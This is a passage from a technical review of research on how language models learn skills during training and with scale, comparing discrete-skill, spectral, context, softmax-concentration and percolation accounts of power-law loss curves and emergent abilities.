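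We would expect Adam to give an exponent between the two predictions, because it behaves partly like gradient descent and partly like sign descent, but a finite list of tasks could also produce one. For 500 tasks with α = 0.4, purely parallel learning would start with a time exponent of 0.29. The formula for finite lists gives a slope of 0.36 after 10 tasks and 0.48 after 50, the latter steeper than the sequential prediction of 0.40. The differences between optimiser settings are better evidence of competition, since all the networks had the same 500 tasks. However, a faster optimiser gets further down the list between steps 1,000 and 10,000, so its curve would look steeper even without competition.

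## Tests of the discrete-skill account, and rival accounts

In multitask sparse parity, the researcher chooses the skills and how often each one occurs, but nobody has a list of skills and frequencies for ordinary text. To test whether language models learn many discrete skills with power-law frequencies, researchers first have to find the skills inside a trained model or in how its loss changed during training.

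### Grouping tokens by their gradients

Michaud and colleagues tested Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting embeddings) on about 10 million tokens of text. They call a token *monogenic* if a single skill determines how well the model predicts it, and *polygenic* if several do. The loss on a monogenic token should drop at one model size. They found such tokens, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. They also had only one run per size, so some of the sharp drops could be due to chance. The tokens didn't split into solved and unsolved ones, as parity tasks do. Most had almost no loss, and the average loss came mainly from tokens where the models gave the correct answer a probability between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 32.

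To look for the skills themselves, they compared gradients. If a model uses the same part of its network for two predictions, the gradients of the two losses should point in similar directions. They took 10,000 tokens to which the smallest Pythia model gave a probability above 90% and calculated the gradient of the loss on each. They then measured the angle between each pair of gradients and used a standard clustering method to group tokens whose gradients were separated by small angles.

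Many, but not all, of the resulting clusters made sense. Most contained predictions of a single token, usually for a shared reason. Others contained predictions of different tokens that followed a more abstract rule, such as continuing a sequence of numbers.

If the clusters are skills, the size of the k-th largest cluster should be proportional to k^(−(1+α)), where α is the exponent with which average loss falls as model size grows. For the Pythia models, α was 0.083, so the expected slope of cluster size against rank on log-log axes is −1.083. The measured slope was about −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, and Michaud and colleagues call the agreement tentative.

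The agreement is weaker than these numbers suggest. A slope of −1.24 means an α of 0.24, nearly three times the expected 0.083. Halving the remaining loss would take 18 times as many parameters with the larger exponent and about 4,200 times as many with the smaller one. The expected slope is also uncertain. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, add a constant for the loss that no model can remove, and find that a model-size exponent of 1/3 then fits the Chinchilla models well. That exponent would predict a slope of −1.33, closer to the measured −1.24 than −1.083 is.

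The clustering also assigns each token to one group, although most tokens seem to be polygenic, meaning that predicting them draws on several skills. It includes only tokens that a very small model already predicts well. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a network learns is discrete.

### Breakthroughs along single directions

The loss curve of a polygenic token may contain several takeoffs. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, try to separate them by dividing each change in a token's loss among directions in weight space. For a small movement of the weights,

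change in loss ≈ Σ (slope along direction b) × (movement along b)

plus a correction for curvature. At regular intervals in training, they choose the direction in which the loss surface curves most sharply, at right angles to those already chosen. They add up each token's changes along each direction, and then group tokens with similar curves.

They first trained a transformer with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the skill of carrying a 1. At most 51% of the tokens in any group involved a carry. After they split the loss by direction, the highest share was 97%. About 36% of the new groups had their breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss was already flat, compared with none of the ordinary groups. In a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 directions they kept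 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

This is good evidence that an average can hide separate learning events, but weaker evidence that the events are sudden. Kangaslahti and colleagues define a breakthrough as the point where a curve accelerates most, and even a very gradual curve has such a point. For each direction, they also discarded the tokens whose loss had risen with movement along it, which were roughly half of the total. A token's loss can fall along one direction while rising along another, so the model may end up no better at predicting that token. The method needs frequent checkpoints and compute-intensive curvature calculations, so the experiments cover only small models.

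### Learning times of single tokens

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, made a simpler measurement on larger models. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the loss on each token and took its midpoint as the token's *learning time*. Their main model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text and code. The loss on a typical token stayed high, dropped over a limited stretch of training and levelled off. The loss on a given token dropped at about the same time in runs with different random starts.

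The models learned many tokens early and progressively fewer later, with learning times roughly following a power law. Wang and colleagues then gave every token the same average curve, so that tokens differed only in their learning times. The sum of these curves still closely matched the speed at which the total loss fell. They found the same across 50 runs with different amounts of data and across 60 models with up to about 6 billion parameters.

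This study shows more directly than any other that the smooth loss of a realistic model averages over events that happen at different times. Part of the match is automatic, though, because curves that fit every token well also fit the average. Tokens are also not the same as skills, and the fitting procedure assigns a learning time even to tokens that improve gradually.

### A number-naming transformer

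Minniti and colleagues tried to recover whole computations on a task simple enough for people to recognise the computations. They trained a three-layer transformer on 300 numbers of up to six digits to write each number in English words, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six".

For each word the model had to predict, and each interval between checkpoints, they calculated how much the overall training update should reduce the loss on that word. The result was a table for each layer, with a row per prediction and a column per interval. They approximated the table with a sum of units, each consisting of a yes-or-no list of the predictions it helps and a curve showing when it helps them. They stopped adding units when the next one would explain less than 3% of the table. Of the 13 candidates, three grew almost entirely in the first interval, and the others grew at various times between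 about steps 250 and 1,500.

Minniti and colleagues then built a second model from these units and trained it to imitate the transformer's internal updates at 200 points in training. It had 35.7% as many parameters as the transformer and predicted the same next word 84.7% of the time when both were given the correct preceding words. The answer for 346 has five parts (four words and an end marker), so if the disagreements were independent, the two models would agree on the whole answer about 44% of the time.

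The yes-or-no lists are built into the method, so they don't show that the transformer itself uses its skills in an all-or-nothing way. The timing is more informative, because nothing in the method forced the units to grow in steps. Minniti and colleagues still have to check whether the same units reappear in other runs, and whether changing a unit has the effect on the transformer that it has on the imitation. Number naming also follows a short list of rules, unlike most text.

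### Power laws without discrete skills

Several theories derive a power law without any sudden learning. One family studies linear models and kernel methods, which learn a weighted sum of features chosen in advance. The features vary a lot along some directions and little along others, and the list of these variances is the *spectrum*. Gradient descent learns each direction at a speed proportional to its variance λₖ. If the correct coefficients are all equally large,

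remaining loss ∝ Σ λₖe^(−2λₖt)

This is the single-weight version of the skill model, with variances instead of frequencies. If the variances fall as k^(−1.5), the loss falls as t^(−1/3), the same as for skills with α = 0.5. But every direction improves from the start, so there are no takeoffs. The exponent depends on the spectrum and, in some of these theories, on the number of layers. Cagnetta and colleagues doubt that these theories explain language models, because language models learn their own features.

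Their own theory starts from two properties of text. The strongest correlation between tokens *n* positions apart falls roughly as n^(−β). The uncertainty about the next token, given the *n* tokens before it, approaches its minimum as n^(−γ). In a dataset of *P* tokens, the sampling noise is about P^(−1/2), so a network can detect correlations only up to a distance of

n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

If the network quickly learns to use all the context within this distance, the remaining loss is the uncertainty that *n** tokens of context leave, which is proportional to

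(n*)^(−γ) ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of short generated stories, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. Doubling the usable context takes 3.4 times as much data and lowers the remaining loss by 20%. For WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers from scratch and found that their learning curves agreed with both predictions, without adjusting any constant to fit the curves' exponents.

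This argument doesn't require any sudden change, since the usable context can grow one token at a time. The experiments reached a usable context of only a few tens of tokens, and Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the theory holds for models trained on trillions of tokens.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, trace the power law to the softmax function. To become nearly certain of one option, a network has to give it a much higher score than the others. Let *s* be the typical size of the scores. Once *s* is large, most of the remaining loss comes from close calls, where the two best options differ in score by about 1 or less. The share of such inputs shrinks in proportion to 1/*s*, and so does the loss. The slope of the loss is then proportional to 1/*s*², and gradient flow gives

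ds/dt ∝ 1/s²

The scores therefore grow as t^(1/3) and the loss falls as t^(−1/3), so halving the remaining loss takes eight times as much training. This holds while the scores are far below their final size, and it requires no power law in the data.

That work placed the bottleneck in the output layer. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, extended the argument to attention heads, which also use softmax. In Pythia-12B, the scores in some heads grew roughly as t^(1/3) late in training, while those in the output layer did not. They also trained a model with 160 million parameters to copy another model's output scores, which removes the output softmax from the loss. Scores in some attention heads still grew roughly as t^(1/3), and the last part of the loss curve had an exponent near 1/3.

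The output layer is therefore unlikely to be the only cause. It is less certain that attention is the cause, because something else could produce both the growing scores and the falling loss. A better test would be to hold attention fixed in its final, concentrated form. If slow concentration is the bottleneck, the loss should then fall faster than t^(−1/3).

The loss can also follow a power law when the frequencies in the data do not. Barkeshli and colleagues trained small transformers on random walks through a network of 8,192 points with randomly placed links. Neither the points nor the steps between them had power-law frequencies, but the loss still followed a power law, with exponents of about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. The result shows that power-law frequencies are not necessary in general. It does not show that they are unnecessary for language models, because the exponents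 usually measured for language are much smaller.

### Why the total curve cannot decide

A loss that falls as t^(−1/3) could come from suddenly learned skills with α = 0.5, from a spectrum that falls as k^(−1.5), or from scores that grow as t^(1/3). Any steadily falling curve can be written as a sum of many small, sudden drops if their timing matches the curve's rate of fall. The total loss determines how much loss disappears at each moment, but not whether a few examples improve suddenly or many improve slightly.

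Comparing the exponents for different resources helps a little in distinguishing the accounts. In the simplest skill model, a model-size exponent of 1/3 implies an exponent of 1/4 for data and training time, whereas Liu and Gore predict 1/3 for all three. Two published estimates of the data exponent for the Chinchilla models, 0.28 and 0.37, differ by about as much as the two predictions do. The skill model can also produce other combinations if rare skills need more parameters or examples than common ones.

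The theories may also describe different stages of training. Liu and Gore suggest that the exponent depends on the data early in training, when the model's predictions are spread over many options, and becomes 1/3 once the predictions are concentrated on a few.

### Observations that could separate the accounts

The accounts differ more in what they imply for single tokens and for changes to training. The last column follows from the mechanisms, and is not a prediction that the theories' authors have all made:

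| Account | Loss on one token | Exponent | Effect of the optimiser | Removing one skill's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete skills | One or more sudden drops | Depends on skill frequencies | Can change the exponent for time | The skill stays unlearned, and unrelated skills keep their curves |
| Spectrum | Gradual from the start | Depends on the spectrum | Can change the exponent for time | Partial losses on all examples that share its directions |
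| Usable context | Gradual, then level | γ/(2β) | Little, if training is long enough | Little, unless β or γ changes |
| Slow concentration | Very gradual | 1/3 | A constant factor, if the optimiser roughly follows the gradient | A constant factor |

The wide spread of learning times that Wang and colleagues measured is consistent with both discrete skills and slow concentration, so it does not distinguish between them. Under slow concentration, if the gap between the two best options is a fraction *g* of the typical score, the model resolves the choice when *s* reaches about 1/*g*, at a time proportional to 1/*g*³. Small gaps of different sizes are about equally common, so the number of tokens resolved per step falls as t^(−4/3). Discrete skills with α = 0.5 give the same result.

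The width of each drop is a better test. It can be measured as the ratio of the training time at which the loss on one example reaches 10% of its starting value to the time at which it reaches 90%. This ratio is 1.3 for a product of two weights that starts at one millionth of its final strength, 22 for a single direction in the spectrum account, and about 6,000 for a choice between two nearly equal options under slow concentration. The limited drops that Wang and colleagues describe therefore fit discrete skills much better than slow concentration alone.

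Wang and colleagues' reconstruction fits the skill model less well in one respect, because it uses a drop of the same width, in steps, for early and late tokens. In the multilinear model, a skill that starts to rise ten times later also takes ten times as long to rise. Equal widths would be closer to the domino model, in which skills are learned one after another and each takes the same time. But when learning times are widely spread, the width of each drop barely affects the total, so the reconstruction's success is not a sensitive test of the width.

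The evidence is mixed on whether data change the exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues' predictions for their two datasets, 0.185 ± 0.013 and 0.141 ± 0.025, differ by only about 1.6 standard errors. Barkeshli and colleagues trained transformers on increasingly simple imitations of language, down to text in which each token depends only on the one before. The exponent for model size changed steadily, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. Slow concentration predicts a stable exponent, but with a value of 1/3 rather than 0.5.

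*Physics of Skill Learning* reported that changing Adam's settings changed the exponents on multitask sparse parity. In the toy models of slow concentration, plain gradient descent and Adam both gave an exponent of about 1/3. Liu and Gore also cite evidence that Muon trains language models faster than Adam by a constant factor, with a similar exponent, which favours a fixed exponent in language models. However, Yizhou Liu and colleagues expect that an optimiser better at rotating the weights could improve on 1/3, so a different exponent would not necessarily refute their theory.

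None of these studies removed all examples of one skill from a language model's training data. Wang and colleagues came closest, by changing how often different examples appeared. They used a model with 290 million parameters to estimate when it would learn each token. From step 2,000, they trained more on passages with many tokens they expected the model to learn by step 3,800, and less on passages with few such tokens. The loss on unseen text fell 11% faster. Learning times are therefore useful for choosing data, but any of the accounts could explain why it helps to train on examples the model is ready to learn from.

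The number-naming transformer had little practice with zeros inside a number, as in 3002, because it trained on only 300 numbers, and it made its largest errors there. A more direct test would leave all such numbers out of training and track how the model learns every other part of the task. If skills are discrete, the model should fail on internal zeros and anything that builds on them, but learn unrelated parts at their usual times.

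## From sudden gains in training to sudden gains with scale

Most of the takeoffs described so far happened within single training runs. The reports that made emergent abilities famous instead compared finished models of different sizes. A takeoff during training can produce a jump in such a comparison if training ends before the takeoff in the smaller models and after it in the larger ones.

### When longer training creates a size threshold

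Suppose developers train every model on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, in batches of a million tokens. A model with 100 million parameters then gets 2,000 steps and one with 10 billion gets 200,000. Suppose also that a skill depends on a product of two weights, starts at one millionth of its final strength and reaches half strength at step 50,000 in every model. By the logistic formula, its strength after *T* steps is about

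1 / (1 + 10^(6(1 − T/50,000)))

| Parameters | 100 million | 1 billion | 2 billion | 3 billion | 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 2,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 200,000 |
| Final strength of the skill | 0.0002% | 0.03% | 5.9% | 94% | 100% |

Someone who tested only the models with 0.1, 1 and 10 billion parameters would find no trace of the skill in the first two and the complete skill in the third. The threshold at 2.5 billion parameters is not due to capacity, since the 1-billion-parameter model would also learn the skill if it trained three times as long.

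More generally, let *N* be model size, and let training steps grow as N^a and takeoff time as N^b. A threshold appears if *a* is greater than *b* and the two curves cross within the range of sizes tested. The rise from 10% to 90%, which takes a factor of 1.38 in training time, takes a factor of 1.38^(1/(a−b)) in model size. In the example, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. Developers often lower the learning rate for larger models, which delays takeoffs. If they divide it by the square root of 10 for each tenfold increase in size, *b* becomes 0.5 and the rise spreads over a factor of 1.9 in model size.

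In Pythia, by contrast, models of every size trained for the same number of steps. This makes *a* zero, so the larger models continued the count better because they took off earlier. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that attention heads learn useful patterns independently, so more heads mean more chances of learning one. They tested this by training one-layer transformers to compute 16 parities, each of 3 bits out of 16. Adding heads lowered the final loss, and even a model with 128 one-dimensional heads learned the task quickly. But adding layers made learning worse, so a larger model doesn't always take off sooner.

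Batch size can also change when the takeoff happens. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that larger batches made induction heads appear earlier, but that the timing changed little beyond a batch size of 128. As Wang argues in *Coupled Scaling*, a comparison between model sizes has to state how data, compute and training time change with size.

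### Thresholds without feedback

A small model can also lack a skill because it has too few units or has seen too few examples. In the multilinear model, both limits produce thresholds even when a single weight replaces each product. More training can help to tell the limits apart:

| What the small model lacks | More steps on the same examples | More steps on new examples | More units, same data and steps |
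|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Skill appears | Skill appears | No change, unless width speeds up learning |
| Examples | Skill stays absent | Skill appears | No change, unless width reduces the examples needed |
| Units | Skill stays absent | Skill stays absent | Skill appears |

When a run uses each example only once, steps and examples increase together, so separating the first two rows requires repeating examples. Even a shortage of steps doesn't prove feedback, because a skill carried by a single weight also needs time to grow.

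### The same transition across budgets and within runs

Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for sudden gains in both kinds of plot in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*. They trained transformers on ten tasks with known algorithms. Five were graph problems, such as breadth-first search and finding shortest paths. The other five were binary addition, binary multiplication, a nested majority vote, finding the run of numbers with the largest sum, and choosing activities that don't overlap in time.

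For each compute budget, they tried many model sizes, batch sizes and learning rates and kept the run with the lowest validation loss. They made the range of budgets wide enough for at least one model to solve all 1,000 test examples. Some budgets exceeded 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, about one ten-millionth of the compute GPT-3 needed for its sudden improvement at arithmetic.

In six of the ten tasks, the loss changed little over a wide range of compute budgets and then fell steeply. In four of these, it was roughly constant before dropping to nearly zero, while in multiplication and breadth-first search it declined slowly first. When Naidu and colleagues fixed the model size and varied only the amount of data, the steep drop remained and became clearer in the graph tasks. It also appeared within individual runs. So in these tasks, a sudden drop in loss across compute budgets doesn't require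 a larger model.

They then trained linear probes, simple formulas that try to read a particular quantity from a network's internal signals. The probes could recover some intermediate results, such as the carry in an addition, while the loss was still nearly flat. Naidu and colleagues call these *quiet features*. To find out whether networks use them, they erased the direction in the signals that each probe relied on, and compared the result with erasing a random direction:

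| Task and feature | Normal loss | Feature erased | Random direction erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit addition, carry | Below 0.000001 | 0.031 | Below 0.000001 |
| 16-bit addition, bit of the first number | Below 0.000001 | Below 0.000001 | Below 0.000001 |
| 32-bit addition, bit of the first number | Below 0.000001 | 0.789 | 0.00004 |
| 16-bit multiplication, carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| Breadth-first search, queue of points to visit | 0.001 | 0.128 | 0.005 |
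| Largest sum, whether the previous number is negative | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Most of these networks had already learned their tasks, as their low losses without erasure show. The erasures therefore show what a trained network relies on, but not that the early features caused the takeoff. Many quiet features became harder to read after the transition, perhaps because the network had replaced them with other representations. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the loss stays flat until all the necessary parts are in place. Clamping the carry from the start of training would test this.

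### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

The example with takeoff fixed at step 50,000 ignores differences between runs. Suppose instead that 50,000 is the median, and that about two-thirds of runs take off within a factor of two of it. By the end of training, the skill has then passed half strength in about 9% of models with 1 billion parameters, 37% with 2 billion, 60% with 3 billion and 98% with 10 billion. This share rises gradually with model size, but in most runs the skill ends up either nearly absent or nearly complete. Even at 2.5 billion parameters, only about 18% of runs end between 10% and 90% of full strength.

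Zhao and colleagues measured such distributions directly in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained 200 transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. As the models grew, the most common score jumped, while the average score and the share of runs above 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually.

Testing only one run per size can easily make this gradual change look like a jump. If four successive sizes succeed with probabilities of 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%, there is a 74% chance that a single run at each size will show one switch from failure to success. The switch can fall between any two neighbouring sizes. Zhao and colleagues found that results rose steadily with size for some random seeds and jumped for others.

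They also found a real capacity limit. In one series, no model with fewer than three layers learned to add the longer numbers, and in another, no model with fewer than two heads per layer did. Successful runs appeared abruptly at these minimum sizes, but models had to be much larger before most runs succeeded.

Zhao and colleagues trained these models until they converged on the training data, so the failures were probably not just runs that stopped before a late takeoff. Some may have settled on a different solution, as happened in another of their experiments, where transformers had to turn statements into questions. Most six-layer models learned the grammatical rule, but some learned a rule based on word order, which gives wrong answers on the test sentences.

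They also tested pretrained Qwen2.5 language models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values 80 times, and each time continued training on news text mixed with questions from the MMLU exam. When 10% of the data were exam questions, the 0.5-billion-parameter models split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other at least 25%, the rate expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored around or above that rate. The two groups remained when they measured loss instead of accuracy. But the low-scoring models failed mainly because they hadn't learned to answer in the required format, so we can't conclude much from this experiment about when models acquire knowledge or reasoning.

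### Arora and Goyal's theory of combined skills

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) take scaling laws as given and ask what a falling loss implies about skills and combinations of skills, without modeling the training process.

Their theory divides text into passages. Understanding a passage requires *k* skills, drawn independently at random from a long list. Multiple-choice questions test whether the model understands the passage. The theory assumes that the average error on these questions closely tracks the *excess loss*, the part of the loss due to the model's shortcomings rather than the unpredictability of language.

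A low average error doesn't guarantee competence at every skill, because the mistakes could all fall on passages that need the same few skills. But each of those passages also needs other, randomly chosen skills, which limits how many skills can have high error rates. Let θ be the share of passages on which the model makes a mistake. Arora and Goyal proved that at least a share 1 − α of skills have an error rate of at most βθ, however the mistakes are distributed, if

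kθ·D > H

where *H* measures how many ways there are to choose the passages with mistakes, and *D* measures how unlikely it is that a random assignment would concentrate the mistakes so heavily:

H = −θ ln θ − (1 − θ) ln(1 − θ)

D = αβ ln β + (1 − αβ) ln((1 − αβ)/(1 − α))

Joining passages two at a time extends the result to pairs of skills. A joined passage needs 2*k* skills, which can be treated as *k* random pairs. It contains a mistake if either half does, so the share with mistakes is at most double the share for single passages. If the model's loss has since halved, the share of joined passages with mistakes is no higher than the original share for single passages. Pairs then have the same guarantee that single skills had before the loss halved.

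In the Chinchilla scaling law, increasing both parameters and data tenfold roughly halves the excess loss. A tenfold increase therefore extends the guarantee from single skills to pairs, and another tenfold increase extends it to combinations of four. For k = 8 and an initial θ of 10%, the inequality limits the error rates for at least 80% of skills or combinations as follows:

| Relative size of model and dataset | 1 | 10 | 100 |
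|---|---|---|---|
| Passages with a mistake | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Error limit for single skills | 31% | 16% | 9% |
| Error limit for pairs | 56% | 31% | 16% |
| Error limit for combinations of four | 98% | 56% | 31% |

The model may do much better than these limits. The limits apply even to combinations that never occurred in training, which matters because 10,000 skills can form about 400 trillion combinations of four. But no value in the table changes abruptly, and Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence".

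The doubling rule also doesn't require that learning one skill speeds up learning another. The chance of getting both skills right is the product of the chances for each if errors are independent. When errors are also rare, the error rate on the pair is about twice the rate on one skill, so halving the error rate on each skill brings the pair's rate down to the original rate for one. Arora and Goyal derive a similar rule without assuming that the model's errors are independent. They assume instead that skills are assigned to passages at random. Real text may violate that assumption, since legal reasoning and legal vocabulary, for example, tend to occur together.

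The theory inspired *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), a test in which a model receives a topic and *k* skills, such as metaphor or a particular form of argument, chosen at random from a list of about 100. The model has to use them all in a few sentences. Most models available in 2023 struggled with three skills, while GPT-4 did reasonably well with five. Yu and colleagues estimated that at least a third of GPT-4's correct five-skill answers combined skills and topic in a way that did not appear in its training text.

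This supports the claim that models can use new combinations, but it doesn't test the doubling rule, because the models differed in much more than scale. A proper test would need models of different sizes trained on the same data in the same way. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) used Skill-Mix to study a model with 13 billion parameters after additional training on texts that combined up to three skills. It doesn't test the effect of scale either, because the model's size was fixed.

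### Thresholds in connections between skills

Other theories do predict a threshold, which depends on how pieces of knowledge are connected. They use ideas from *percolation*, the study of how random links join points into clusters. When there are few links, all the clusters are small. Beyond a critical number of links, one cluster quickly grows to include a large share of the points.

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to a transformer trained on an artificial language. The language had 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. An entity could have only properties from its own class, and the training text contained only some of the possible pairs. In the theory, each pair the model has seen links an entity to a property. Once enough links join into a large cluster, the model can infer that an entity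 and a property belong together even if it has never seen them paired.

For *E* entities and *K* properties, the critical number of links is about √(EK). For a class with 90 entities and 1,800 properties, this is about 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs. Since the model sees new pairs at a roughly steady rate, the theory predicts that the transition time is proportional to √K when the number of entities is fixed, so quadrupling the number of properties should double it.

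When Lubana and colleagues varied the number of descriptive properties, K, the model's ability to match properties to entities rose sharply at the predicted times. The prediction failed for a second task, putting scrambled sentences in order. There, the time before the rise grew as K^1.5, so quadrupling the number of properties made it eight times as long. With twice as many entities, the exponent rose to nearly 2. The researchers cannot explain this, but suspect that the task also depends on other mechanisms. Even for the matching task, they predicted only how the transition time changes, not its absolute value, which also depends on how many times the model must see a pair to learn it.

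*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (Nayak and Varshney, 2024) describes a threshold in compute rather than training time. In its model, a network with a larger compute budget can learn more concepts from more text. Two skills become linked when they occur together through enough different pairs of learned concepts and the network has all their prerequisites. Nayak and Varshney assume that the network can combine any two skills joined by a chain of links, even if it has never seen them together.

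If each skill has *c* links on average, the share γ of skills in the largest cluster satisfies

γ = 1 − e^(−cγ)

For a large number of skills, this share is essentially zero until *c* passes 1. It is 58% at *c* = 1.5, 80% at *c* = 2 and 94% at *c* = 3. A task that needs *m* skills from the same level has accuracy of at least γ^m, so for four skills the lower limits at these values of *c* are about 12%, 40% and 78%. Tasks that draw on skills from many levels improve more smoothly, because each level has its own threshold. If the levels form separate groups, accuracy can level off between rises.

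Nayak and Varshney contrast this threshold with the gradual improvement in Arora and Goyal's theory. The theories differ because Arora and Goyal limit the error rate on passages that need a combination of skills, while Nayak and Varshney assume that a combination works once a chain of links exists. Neither theory describes how weights change during training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) extends the linked-skill model to the computation a language model performs when answering a question, but it applies the same assumptions without testing them.

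### What evidence from large models would count

The size threshold in the first example follows from the takeoff time and the training budget. For real language models, the main uncertainty is how takeoff time depends on size. Baherwani and colleagues measured this only on elementary tasks and in models of up to 410 million parameters, and they leave open whether the pattern holds for larger models and more sophisticated abilities. The theorems about combined and connected skills hold for random graphs, but only the percolation model's timing prediction has been tested, and only in an artificial language.

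The loss threshold that Du and colleagues found for exam accuracy is some indirect evidence from larger models. The threshold was about the same at every model size, so a smaller model can probably reach it by training longer, as in the worked example. We can't tell from the threshold what changes inside the model at that loss.

A direct test would use a series of models above a billion parameters, with several runs per size and frequent checkpoints. Researchers could measure when a skill starts to improve sharply in each run and check whether those times predict which finished models have the skill. They could also keep training the small models that lack it. If the skill then appears at the predicted time, the original threshold came from the training budget rather than model capacity.

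Researchers would need to intervene in training to show that feedback between components helps set the threshold. Baherwani and colleagues intervened in small transformers trained on an artificial task, where longer inputs lengthened the plateau. When they biased attention towards the correct positions throughout training, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps at every input length. If supplying one component of a skill in the same way let smaller language models learn the skill, and the remaining components also developed sooner, that would be good evidence for joint learning. To test the connectivity theories, researchers could remove the texts that link two groups of skills while keeping the number of examples of each skill the same. If these theories are right, combinations of skills across the groups would then appear only in larger models, or not at all.

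*From Approximation to Emergence* lists as an open question whether measurements on small models can predict the threshold for larger ones. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* makes a related prediction. It estimates a composite task's learning curve from the curves of tasks with similar internal representations, and on average these estimates account for 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. But the other curves come from the same model, and the composite task's representation comes from prompts that the model has answered correctly. The method therefore can't yet predict when a skill that no existing model has will first appear.
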